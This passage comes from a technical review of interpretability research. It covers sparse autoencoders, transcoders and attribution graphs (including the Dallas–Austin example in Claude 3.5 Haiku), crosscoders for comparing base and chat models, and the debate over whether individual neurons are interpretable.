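This test also included the four similar Matryoshka SAEs that only seven of 34 metrics distinguished. Four of those seven measured reconstruction, and the other three were two versions of the newer probing evaluation and one score from the editing test. On several of the remaining 27 metrics, each of the three training seeds produced a different winner, so a developer who trained each design once would have picked one largely by luck.

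Chanin trained 35 SAEs, each with room for 4,096 features, on synthetic data with 16,384 known features. A perfect SAE, built with the correct directions and strengths, scored lower on SCR than 11 of the trained ones. SAEs whose directions matched the true ones more closely also tended to score worse on SCR, with a correlation of −0.64 when 500 latents were removed. Probing scores tracked this match much better, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 on tasks involving features the SAE had room for.

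The audit found that on SAEBench's older probing evaluation with one latent, two SAEs had to differ by 0.035 before a comparison of single runs was reliable. In the comparison with random dictionaries, the soft-frozen SAE trailed by 0.03, so the near-tie may reflect the evaluation's imprecision more than any similarity between the dictionaries. Reconstruction error is a far more precise measure, but a low error doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

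### Discovery and atomic features

Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts. The probing comparisons do little to refute this, because they all begin with a concept that someone has already named and labeled. Kantamneni and colleagues themselves see a possible advantage for SAEs here, since an SAE separates many properties that might be relevant, while a probe gives one direction for one question. Tools for labeling those properties already exist, but the labels still need checking. For example, one latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989 but was labeled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

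Seed instability also matters less for discovery than for other uses of sparse autoencoders. If a latent leads a researcher to a real pattern, the researcher can confirm it by other means, even if another seed would have missed it. Instability is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features, for instance to show that it has no feature for deception.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that larger SAEs could come much closer to such a list. They assume that a model builds each representation from a few of M fixed directions, or atoms:

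f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where aᵢ is an atom's direction, zᵢ(x) is its strength on text x, and at most K strengths are above zero. If the directions are distinct enough and the texts cover every combination of K atoms richly enough, no other dictionary can describe every text exactly with fewer than K entries per text. Any dictionary with fewer than M entries needs at least 2K of them for some texts.

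They illustrate the idea with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for both. The word saves space until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word meaning "no sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" work better over a wide range of scenes.

The theory allows different SAEs to learn different latents. It implies that a small SAE finds the most common atoms and that larger ones keep these and add rarer ones, provided the number of active latents is suitable. Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for one model and 69.4% for the other had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions,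 compared with at most 15% for principal components.

The theory also predicts that a general feature lost to splitting will return in a large enough SAE. The table shows how often the latent that best matched "starts with a" in one of the models was active on inputs beginning with each pair of letters.

| Latents in the SAE | ab | ah | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.993 |
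| 2,048 | 0.236 | 1.000 | 0.339 | 0.388 |
| 131,072 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 0.980 |

The smallest SAE has one latent for the whole family. The middle-sized one has latents that each blend "a" with a particular pair, such as "ab", so none covers every word. The largest has enough latents for "a" and for each pair.

Width may not be the main reason for the recovery, however. The two smaller SAEs had 32 latents active per text and the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues raised the limit to 128 for the smaller SAEs, the general feature no longer disappeared. Too strict a limit on active latents therefore seems to cause much of the splitting. But Paulo and Belrose found that TopK SAEs with more active latents were less stable across seeds, as did Gerasimov and colleagues.

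The results are good evidence that SAEs of different sizes have much in common, but weaker evidence for atoms. About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs still lacked a match in at least one larger SAE. Between the largest SAEs for the two models, about 11,000 latents, or 8% of each dictionary, matched based on when they were active. The mathematical guarantee covers only a small fraction of a large SAE's latents, though simulations recovered many more. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the theory on residual streams, which most of the less favorable studies examined.

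## Transcoders and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into latents, but it doesn't show how the latents in one layer affect those in the next. The MLP between them is nonlinear, so the effect of one latent on another depends on the rest of the activation. A transcoder addresses this by approximating the MLP. It has an encoder and a decoder like an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from its input x instead of reconstructing x.

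Once transcoders stand in for the MLPs, a latent s in an early layer adds its strength f_s(x) times its decoder direction d_s to the residual stream, and a latent t in a later layer takes the dot product of the stream with its encoder vector e_t. The contribution of s to t along this path is

f_s(x) × (d_s · e_t).

*Circuit Insights* (2025) takes the formula from 2024 work by Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues and notes that only the first factor, the strength of s, depends on the prompt. If s has a strength of 3 and d_s · e_t is 0.5, s adds 1.5 to t's input. Attention heads can carry the same signal to other tokens, which adds similar terms.

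Models often repeat the same information in many layers, so ordinary transcoders can produce long chains of near-duplicates. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", one such chain had seven steps, all of them latents for Copenhagen. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, shortened these chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. If a_k lists the strengths of the latents at layer k, the prediction for the MLP output at layer ℓ is

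ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ a₁ + W₂→ℓ a₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ.

Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The extra decoders make training compute-intensive. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take about 3,844 hours on an H100 GPU.

### Building a graph for one prompt

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might work out that the state is Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

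The team first trained a CLT with 30 million latents, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it failed to reproduce roughly a fifth of the MLPs' output.

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's prediction gives a replacement model. Errors build up because each layer receives slightly wrong inputs from the layers before it. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, and their best replacement model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of prompts. They excluded easy cases by keeping only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters on prompts from the paper's own tasks, so such figures are hard to interpret without knowing the prompts.

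A replacement model that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer, so the researchers build a local replacement model that is valid for only one prompt. At each layer and token, they add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the CLT's prediction. They also freeze the attention patterns (the weights that heads give to earlier tokens) and the layer normalization divisors at their values from the original run. The local model's output then matches the original model's exactly. This match isn't evidence that the CLT is accurate, because the error terms would correct the output of even a CLT with random weights.

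After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is each latent's own activation threshold, so influences between latents simply add up. The attribution graph has a node for every active latent at every token, and nodes for the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the likely outputs. The edge from s to t has the weight

edge(s→t) = (strength of s) × w(s→t),

where w(s→t) sums all the routes from s's decoder directions to t's encoder vector, either straight along the residual stream or through the frozen attention heads. Suppose a Texas latent receives 3 from Dallas latents, 1 from latents for "state" and 0.5 from error terms. Its reading before the threshold is 4.5, and two thirds of it comes from Dallas.

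Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the influence of each node on each other node along paths of any length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

For example, suppose the output "Austin" gets 60% of its input from a "say Austin" latent and 40% from a "Texas" latent, and the "say Austin" latent gets half of its input from the "Texas" latent. The total influence of the "Texas" latent on the output is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. By default, the researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

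The pruned graph can still include hundreds of nodes. The researchers read the texts that activate each latent and manually group latents with similar roles into "supernodes". On a prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", for instance, three latents that responded to "digital" in different contexts could be grouped because only the word's first letter, D, mattered.

In the finished Dallas graph, the "Dallas" group promotes the "Texas" group, and the "capital" group promotes the "say a capital" group. "Texas" and "say a capital" both promote "say Austin". Direct edges also connect "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the replacement model uses both the two-step path through "Texas" and a direct path.

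### Testing the graph in the original model

Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on Haiku itself. They set a group of latents to a negative multiple of its usual strength, changed Haiku's MLP outputs accordingly, and let the model complete the prompt. Inhibiting the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected the "say a capital" group, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" group made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas group and activated the California latents they had found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

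The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step. As *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues, an attribution graph explains the replacement model, and it explains the original only if the replacement is faithful. The latents in this test came from the CLT, but Haiku produced the answer "Sacramento", so the test is partly independent of the CLT.

The effects on other latents are weaker evidence. A CLT latent writes to many layers, so researchers have to choose a range of layers for the intervention and hold the MLP outputs within it at values computed in advance. Any latent inside the range must then respond as its direct edges predict. Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the range with the largest effect, and often had to push latents well beyond their normal values to change the output. Lindsey and colleagues, however, fixed their labels and groups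 before seeing the results, and they regard changes in the model's output as the most important test.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every latent in the graph and recorded the effects on later latents. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph predicted, although some of this agreement is built in for the reason just given. In another test, they made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects, so a graph's long chains are less trustworthy than its short steps.

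*DifFRACT* (2026) gives some further support from image generators. It used graphs to choose which latents to ablate in order to override the color a model gives an object by default. Ablating these latents corrected the color more often, and destroyed the object less often, than ablating latents chosen because they were active at the same time. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, one of the models tested, ablating the graph-chosen latents still destroyed a third of the objects.

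### Graphs on open models

In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library for building attribution graphs, with a web interface on Neuronpedia. By August, people had made over 7,000 graphs there, according to a replication report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and two other organizations.

The Dallas result replicated in Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from another company. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the model activated Texas latents and then "say Austin" latents, and it also had shortcut paths. Some people worked on both the original study and the replication report, so the confirmation isn't fully independent.

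Other graphs showed less tidy mechanisms. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Some latents were active only for years ending in numbers close to 11 and promoted larger numbers, while others promoted larger numbers for any year. One promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. Earlier researchers had described this task's circuit differently, and Goodfire's team suspects that sparse training favors narrow latents.

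In Llama 3.2 1B, researchers found latents that track how the model reads ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" may be the object of "changed" or the subject of the next clause. Altering these latents changed how the model continued the sentence. Jin and Harrasse's *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* applied cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) to small models trained on five languages. Middle-layer latents were the most likely to respond to several languages, even when 90% of the training text was English.

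Researchers can also use ordinary per-layer transcoders, which take less compute to train. In tests by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) generally gave better graphs for the same number of parameters, but not dramatically better.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they say even these show only a small fraction of what the model does.

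Error terms limit what an attribution graph can explain, because they influence other nodes but have no explanation of their own. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from latents or tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error term. In one example graph, a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while per-layer transcoders scored 0.78 and 0.37. The replacement score is lower because errors compound along a path. If 20% of the input at every step comes from error terms, 64% of the influence remains after two steps (0.8²) and 41% after four (0.8⁴).

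Pruning an attribution graph hides more of the model's computation. On a prompt about an acronym, the default graph with 55 nodes had a completeness score of 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a version with 236 nodes. Attribution graphs work worst on unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on those words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

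Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show that a head moved information from one token to another, but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a latent on the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which uses the open library to study planning, notes the same limit in its graphs, whose edges give direct effects exactly but ignore any influence on attention patterns.

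In principle one can break down attention too. The score that a head gives to a token is a product of two activations, one from each token, with a matrix M between them. If both activations are sums of latents, each pair of latents i and j contributes

(strength of i) × (strength of j) × (dᵢᵀ M dⱼ).

The number of pairs of latents makes this difficult. With 235 active latents on each token, there are about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of tokens, and several heads may be involved. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues mention a 2025 extension that accounts for attention, but as of August 2025 nobody had reproduced it on open models.

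Attribution graphs also show only active latents, but an answer sometimes depends on a latent that another one has switched off. In Haiku, for example, latents for familiar names suppress latents for "can't answer". Finding the suppressed latents required comparing prompts with known and unknown names.

The manual grouping is harder to evaluate. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. A group labeled "say during" would therefore contain different latents on different prompts, so it is hard to tell whether two graphs show the same mechanism. The researchers tried several automatic ways of grouping latents, but none could replace the manual work. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce that work.

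### Matching the output by a different route

A transcoder can predict an MLP's output perfectly and still compute it differently. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 writes "Copenhagen", and the MLP in layer 2 reads this and writes "Denmark". A single layer 1 latent in a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can learn to write both, matching both outputs on every prompt with zero reconstruction error. But if a researcher removes "Copenhagen" from the output of layer 1, the original model stops writing "Denmark", while the CLT still writes it.

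Ameisen and colleagues think something like this may have happened on the Zagreb prompt. With per-layer transcoders, the graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing each other from layer to layer, but the CLT's graph did not. So the shorter paths that make CLT graphs readable may not be ones the original model uses.

Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers, but they too can misrepresent the computation within a layer. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared how transcoders and the MLPs they imitate respond to small changes in the input. Some latents had an encoder and decoder that both closely matched those of a single MLP neuron. In the late layers of many of the 13 open transcoders studied, these latents made up around half of all latent activity. They accounted for most of the agreement with the MLP's responses. The remaining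 latents helped reconstruct the output but responded to input changes differently from the MLP.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also argue that retraining a transcoder with a new seed reproduces only the neuron-like latents. Their counts support this better for small transcoders than for large ones. With about 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those were neuron-like. With a million latents, 22,000 had a match, and fewer than half of those were neuron-like. At both sizes, most latents did not recur, as with SAEs.

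After a small trained correction, the most active neurons reproduced the model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, even though they reconstructed the MLP's output less well. Such results have led some researchers to build graphs directly from neurons, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

A closer match to the original model's predictions doesn't guarantee a better graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues fine-tuned transcoders for GPT-2 to bring the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. This worked, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They also warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. There is evidence that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by something like rotation, whereas attribution graphs for addition show separate latents for particular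 combinations of digits. Both descriptions may predict the same answers, but a graph for one sum doesn't show a rule that covers all sums.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* found no circuit for extracting information in its smallest model, and argues that a poor replacement model can't be the reason, given its 98.7% agreement with the original. High agreement makes that explanation less likely but can't rule it out, because the replacement model could produce the same tokens without the original's circuit.

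### Comparing two models with crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE whose latents reconstruct several activations at once, with a separate decoder direction for each activation. The activations can come from different layers of one model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a crosscoder of this kind on an 18-layer model reached a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents.

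They can also come from two models, such as a base model and the chat model that a developer made by training it further. The researcher runs the same text through both, which gives an activation x from the base model and y from the chat model. If latent i has the direction uᵢ in the base model and vᵢ in the chat model, the usual loss is

L = ‖x − Σᵢ fᵢuᵢ‖² + ‖y − Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖).

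A latent with a long vᵢ and a uᵢ close to zero seems to represent a concept that only the chat model has. If such latents were reliable, a developer could use them to see what the extra training added.

In 2025, Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues showed that many of these "new" latents are artifacts of the sparsity penalty, which can reduce a latent's contribution to one model to zero. For example, if a latent should contribute 2 to the chat model's activation and 0.15 to the base model's, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.4, then the part of the loss that depends on the base model's contribution c is (0.15 − c)² + 0.4c, which is lowest at c = 0. The contribution to the chat model shrinks only from 2 to 1.8, as it would in an ordinary SAE. The latent therefore appears to be specific to the chat model, even though the concept exists in both.

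The penalty also does not discourage splitting a shared concept into two latents. A shared latent that contributes 1 to each model adds λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the penalty. A latent for the base model alone and another for the chat model alone add the same total, λ + λ. The chat-only latent would again look like something new.

Minder and colleagues identified such cases by measuring how much of each supposedly new latent was present in the base model's activations. When they compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both problems were common in the standard crosscoder. They were much rarer in a BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their size. Without the size penalty, nothing pushes weak contributions to zero, and the limit discourages splitting a concept because that uses two active latents where one would do. The BatchTopK crosscoder's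 chat-only latents included several related to refusing requests, and steering with them changed the model's behavior.

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) extends the comparison to attribution graphs. It adds transcoder latents to a base model to capture how a reasoning model's computation differs, then draws graphs whose only nodes are these latents, the prompt's tokens and the outputs, which keeps the graphs focused on what changed. The base model's own MLPs still pass influence between the nodes, but the graph doesn't break them down. However, the researchers generated the responses with the adapted base model, so a graph may explain an answer that the reasoning model would not have given.

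## Neurons and weights as the units of explanation

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders are separate networks, so anyone who uses one to explain a model has to show that it works like the original. Researchers accepted this requirement because a model's own neurons seemed too tangled to interpret. Several groups disputed that in late 2026, and researchers are again arguing about whether a network has to be untangled before it can be studied. Others analyze the weights instead of neurons or latents.

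### The original case for superposition in neurons

The superposition hypothesis explains tangled neurons as a way to save space. Suppose a layer has four neurons and the model needs to track six rare features. Four neurons form six different pairs, so the model can give each feature its own pair. An active feature sets both of its neurons to 1, and a later neuron detects the feature that belongs to neurons 1 and 2 by computing

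ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1).

Four neurons can represent six features if each feature turns on a different pair of neurons. A detector for each feature then outputs 1 if both neurons in its pair are on and 0 if only one is. This works as long as the features occur one at a time. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the one for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are on and all six detectors respond, four of them wrongly. This seldom happens when features are rare, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of neurons, reaching 4,950 for 100 neurons. But a researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would find it active for three unrelated features.

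However, a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two neurons compute A + B and A − B, where A and B are features, each neuron responds to both features, but there is no superposition because there are as many dimensions as features. Conversely, the residual stream may hold features in superposition even when each neuron responds to only one feature.

The best-known evidence came from image models. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and in a circuit published in 2020, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. The evidence from language models was that their neurons were hard to describe with the tools of the time. Their median score was 0 in the ratings by Bricken and colleagues, and a 2023 OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. These results don't establish that superposition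 was the reason.

### One main job per neuron?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked on both the car circuit and the OpenAI project, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence. No later neuron in the car circuit used the combination of dog neurons, whereas the four-neuron scheme above is useful only if there are detectors for each pair.

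Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early work. The original model's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. The retrained model had newer architectural features but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars instead of one for each kind. This tests superposition fairly directly, because superposition predicts that a network short of neurons will mix unrelated things. However, image models may need far fewer rare features than language models do.

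Neurons in current language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU kind. Many models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of its input x:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns strongly negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor acts as a gate and the second usually sets the sign. If the first reading is 3 and the second is −2, the activation is about −5.7. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed output vector w to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in the opposite direction from a positive one. Cammarata treats the two signs as separate "poles".

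In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A neuron whose two signs have unrelated jobs would count here as two poles with one main job each, so the share of neurons with one main job could be lower.

The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron activates most strongly on text about the Titanic, but its weaker activations include text about other voyages and steam engines. Based on relatively small samples and only strong activations, Cammarata estimates that the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures is closer to 97%.

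Deciding what counts as one job is even harder. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron acquires new uses during training while keeping its old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A rater who saw only the texts might well count two jobs where someone who had watched the neuron develop would count one. The 90% therefore means little until we know how often raters would find a connection between texts taken from two random neurons. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the number as precise.

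### Removing weak activations and predicting strong ones

A companion paper from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more measurable evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. When the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

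That result shows that strong activations account for most of the effect, but not that anyone can interpret them. To interpret them, Tigges and colleagues looked at which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or had several but with one accounting for nearly all of their causal effect. By this method, a neuron that is active on seemingly unrelated texts can still have a single role if the rest of the network uses it the same way each time. The researchers also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

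They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested whether another model could predict the neuron's behavior from it:

- The judge was 95% accurate at predicting whether a neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text.
- Token-by-token predictions of strong activations could replace the real ones well enough to repair 73% of the damage from removing the neuron. The 100% mark is the most damage that the researchers considered restorable.
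- Agents could write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

Random text is an easy comparison because a description such as "Colorado" would separate passages about Colorado from random ones even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. As with descriptions of SAE latents, most of the judge's detections could still be false alarms if a neuron is seldom active. The repair test is more demanding because it requires the right activation strength at each token, but it covers only the range in which descriptions work best. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the highest or lowest 3%.

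Goodfire has a commercial interest in these conclusions because it sells interpretability products and services. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to give extra weight to evidence from other groups.

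### What a neuron adds to the output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two subjects are otherwise unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the output toward "John". The automated description of what activates it does not mention John.

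Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their test is narrower than Cammarata's. The John neuron passes it despite its unrelated inputs, and so would a neuron that added one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative. The test also relies on the J-lens, a method for translating vectors into words, so it misses any concept the lens doesn't show.

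They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Facts were spread out, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make the model get one wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without mixing unrelated things. Each fact could use a different combination of neurons, as in the four-neuron scheme, but here every neuron is meaningful by itself.

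Neurons also need to do well against simpler methods. In their post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons without labeled data and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered models about as well as trained methods did. SAE latents had also tended to do worse than trained classifiers, but neurons, unlike SAE latents, don't require training a dictionary.

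### How many neurons a model needs

The sparsity result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models. It measured how many neurons each model must keep on at each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest had 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed more of them. The number needed rose with model size in all four families of dense models (those without mixture-of-experts layers).

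| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The shares for the dense models are well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept, partly because the 7.8% excludes a shared expert in Goodfire's model that runs on every token and that the researchers left untouched. With the shared expert included, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to 12%, so one can still remove most activations, though not quite as many as the 7.8% implies.

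Routing tokens to experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that a neuron's strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens only when measured on the tokens that the router sends to that neuron's expert. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity came from the sorting. It is unclear whether this applies to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

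These counts are compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because a large model could use 286,000 neurons with one job each. A 2.9% limit is also stricter for larger models because their loss is lower. It allows a rise of 0.087 from a loss of 3 but only 0.058 from a loss of 2. But the counts do make it harder to explain a whole prediction neuron by neuron. Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder used only about 235 latents per token, though it was far from exact. Explaining a single behavior may take far fewer neurons than keeping the overall loss low, and Arora and colleagues had already found neurons to be as sparse a basis as SAEs. As of late November 2026, inneratom-ai was planning a labeling study to test the 90% figure.

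Another reply is that descriptions should hold on unusual inputs, since a main reason to study a model's internals is to anticipate unexpected behavior. testingthewaters (2026) makes this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* and suggests testing descriptions on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens that make models malfunction, and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes a simple baseline, checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behavior better than the prompt does. A neuron with one function on ordinary web text might well behave differently on a jailbreak, especially if its weak activations matter more there.

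### Compression in the residual stream

Neurons could be mostly clean while the model compresses information elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes this position for models that are well trained and close to full capacity. Linsefors gives four reasons:

- Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
- The residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do.
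- Correcting the errors is probably not worth what it costs the network.
- A method that splits up a model's weights found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there are neurons.

The second reason fits the design of a transformer, because every layer's neurons have to write to the same stream. The four-neuron scheme shows why correction takes many neurons. The model saved two neurons but then needed six as detectors to recover the features.

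Even if every neuron were clear, compression in the stream would still make circuits hard to read. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) showed this in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated virtual weights, which measure how strongly one unit acts on another through the stream. For example, the virtual weight from an input token to an output token is the dot product of the vector the input token adds to the stream and the output token's stored vector. Because 4,096 tokens share 256 dimensions, many of these products can't be zero even when the tokens are unrelated.

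The largest virtual weight from "IN" was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The researchers call such useless or harmful connections interference weights. The model still completed "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". The three paths to the output each ranked a different token first ("Mrs", "ely" and "ATION"), but all three gave "E" a fairly high score.

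To separate interference from real circuits, Turner and colleagues measured a weight's helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when one removes the weight. Since this takes a lot of compute, they also used a cheaper measure of how much a weight changes the output:

effectiveness = ½ × average over texts of Varₚ(a),

where a lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities p. If a weight adds 2 to the logit of a single token with probability 0.5, the formula gives ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5. If the token's probability is 0.001, the result is about 0.002. A large weight toward an implausible token thus hardly matters, and "utions" scored around a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN".

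Writing out every connection in a model with 2.9 million parameters produced about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07, but that still left some 50 million. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the original number of parameters, the model did much worse. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights lowered the loss on average, so a better filter would not help much. They suspect that different units would give a sparser description.

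These results are good evidence for compression in the residual stream. The connection from "IN" to "utions" runs directly from input to output, so it doesn't involve the transcoder the researchers used for the MLP, though the transcoder could account for some of the confusion elsewhere. The results provide little evidence about whether the neurons themselves are in superposition, and a larger model with a wider stream may have less interference.

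### Models trained with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model with few connections from the start. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with nearly all of their weights fixed at zero, so that each unit connects to only a few others. For each task, they then trained a mask that removes as much of the model as possible, leaving a small circuit. According to Turner and colleagues' summary, sparser weights made the models easier to interpret but less capable, and larger models had a better trade-off between the two.

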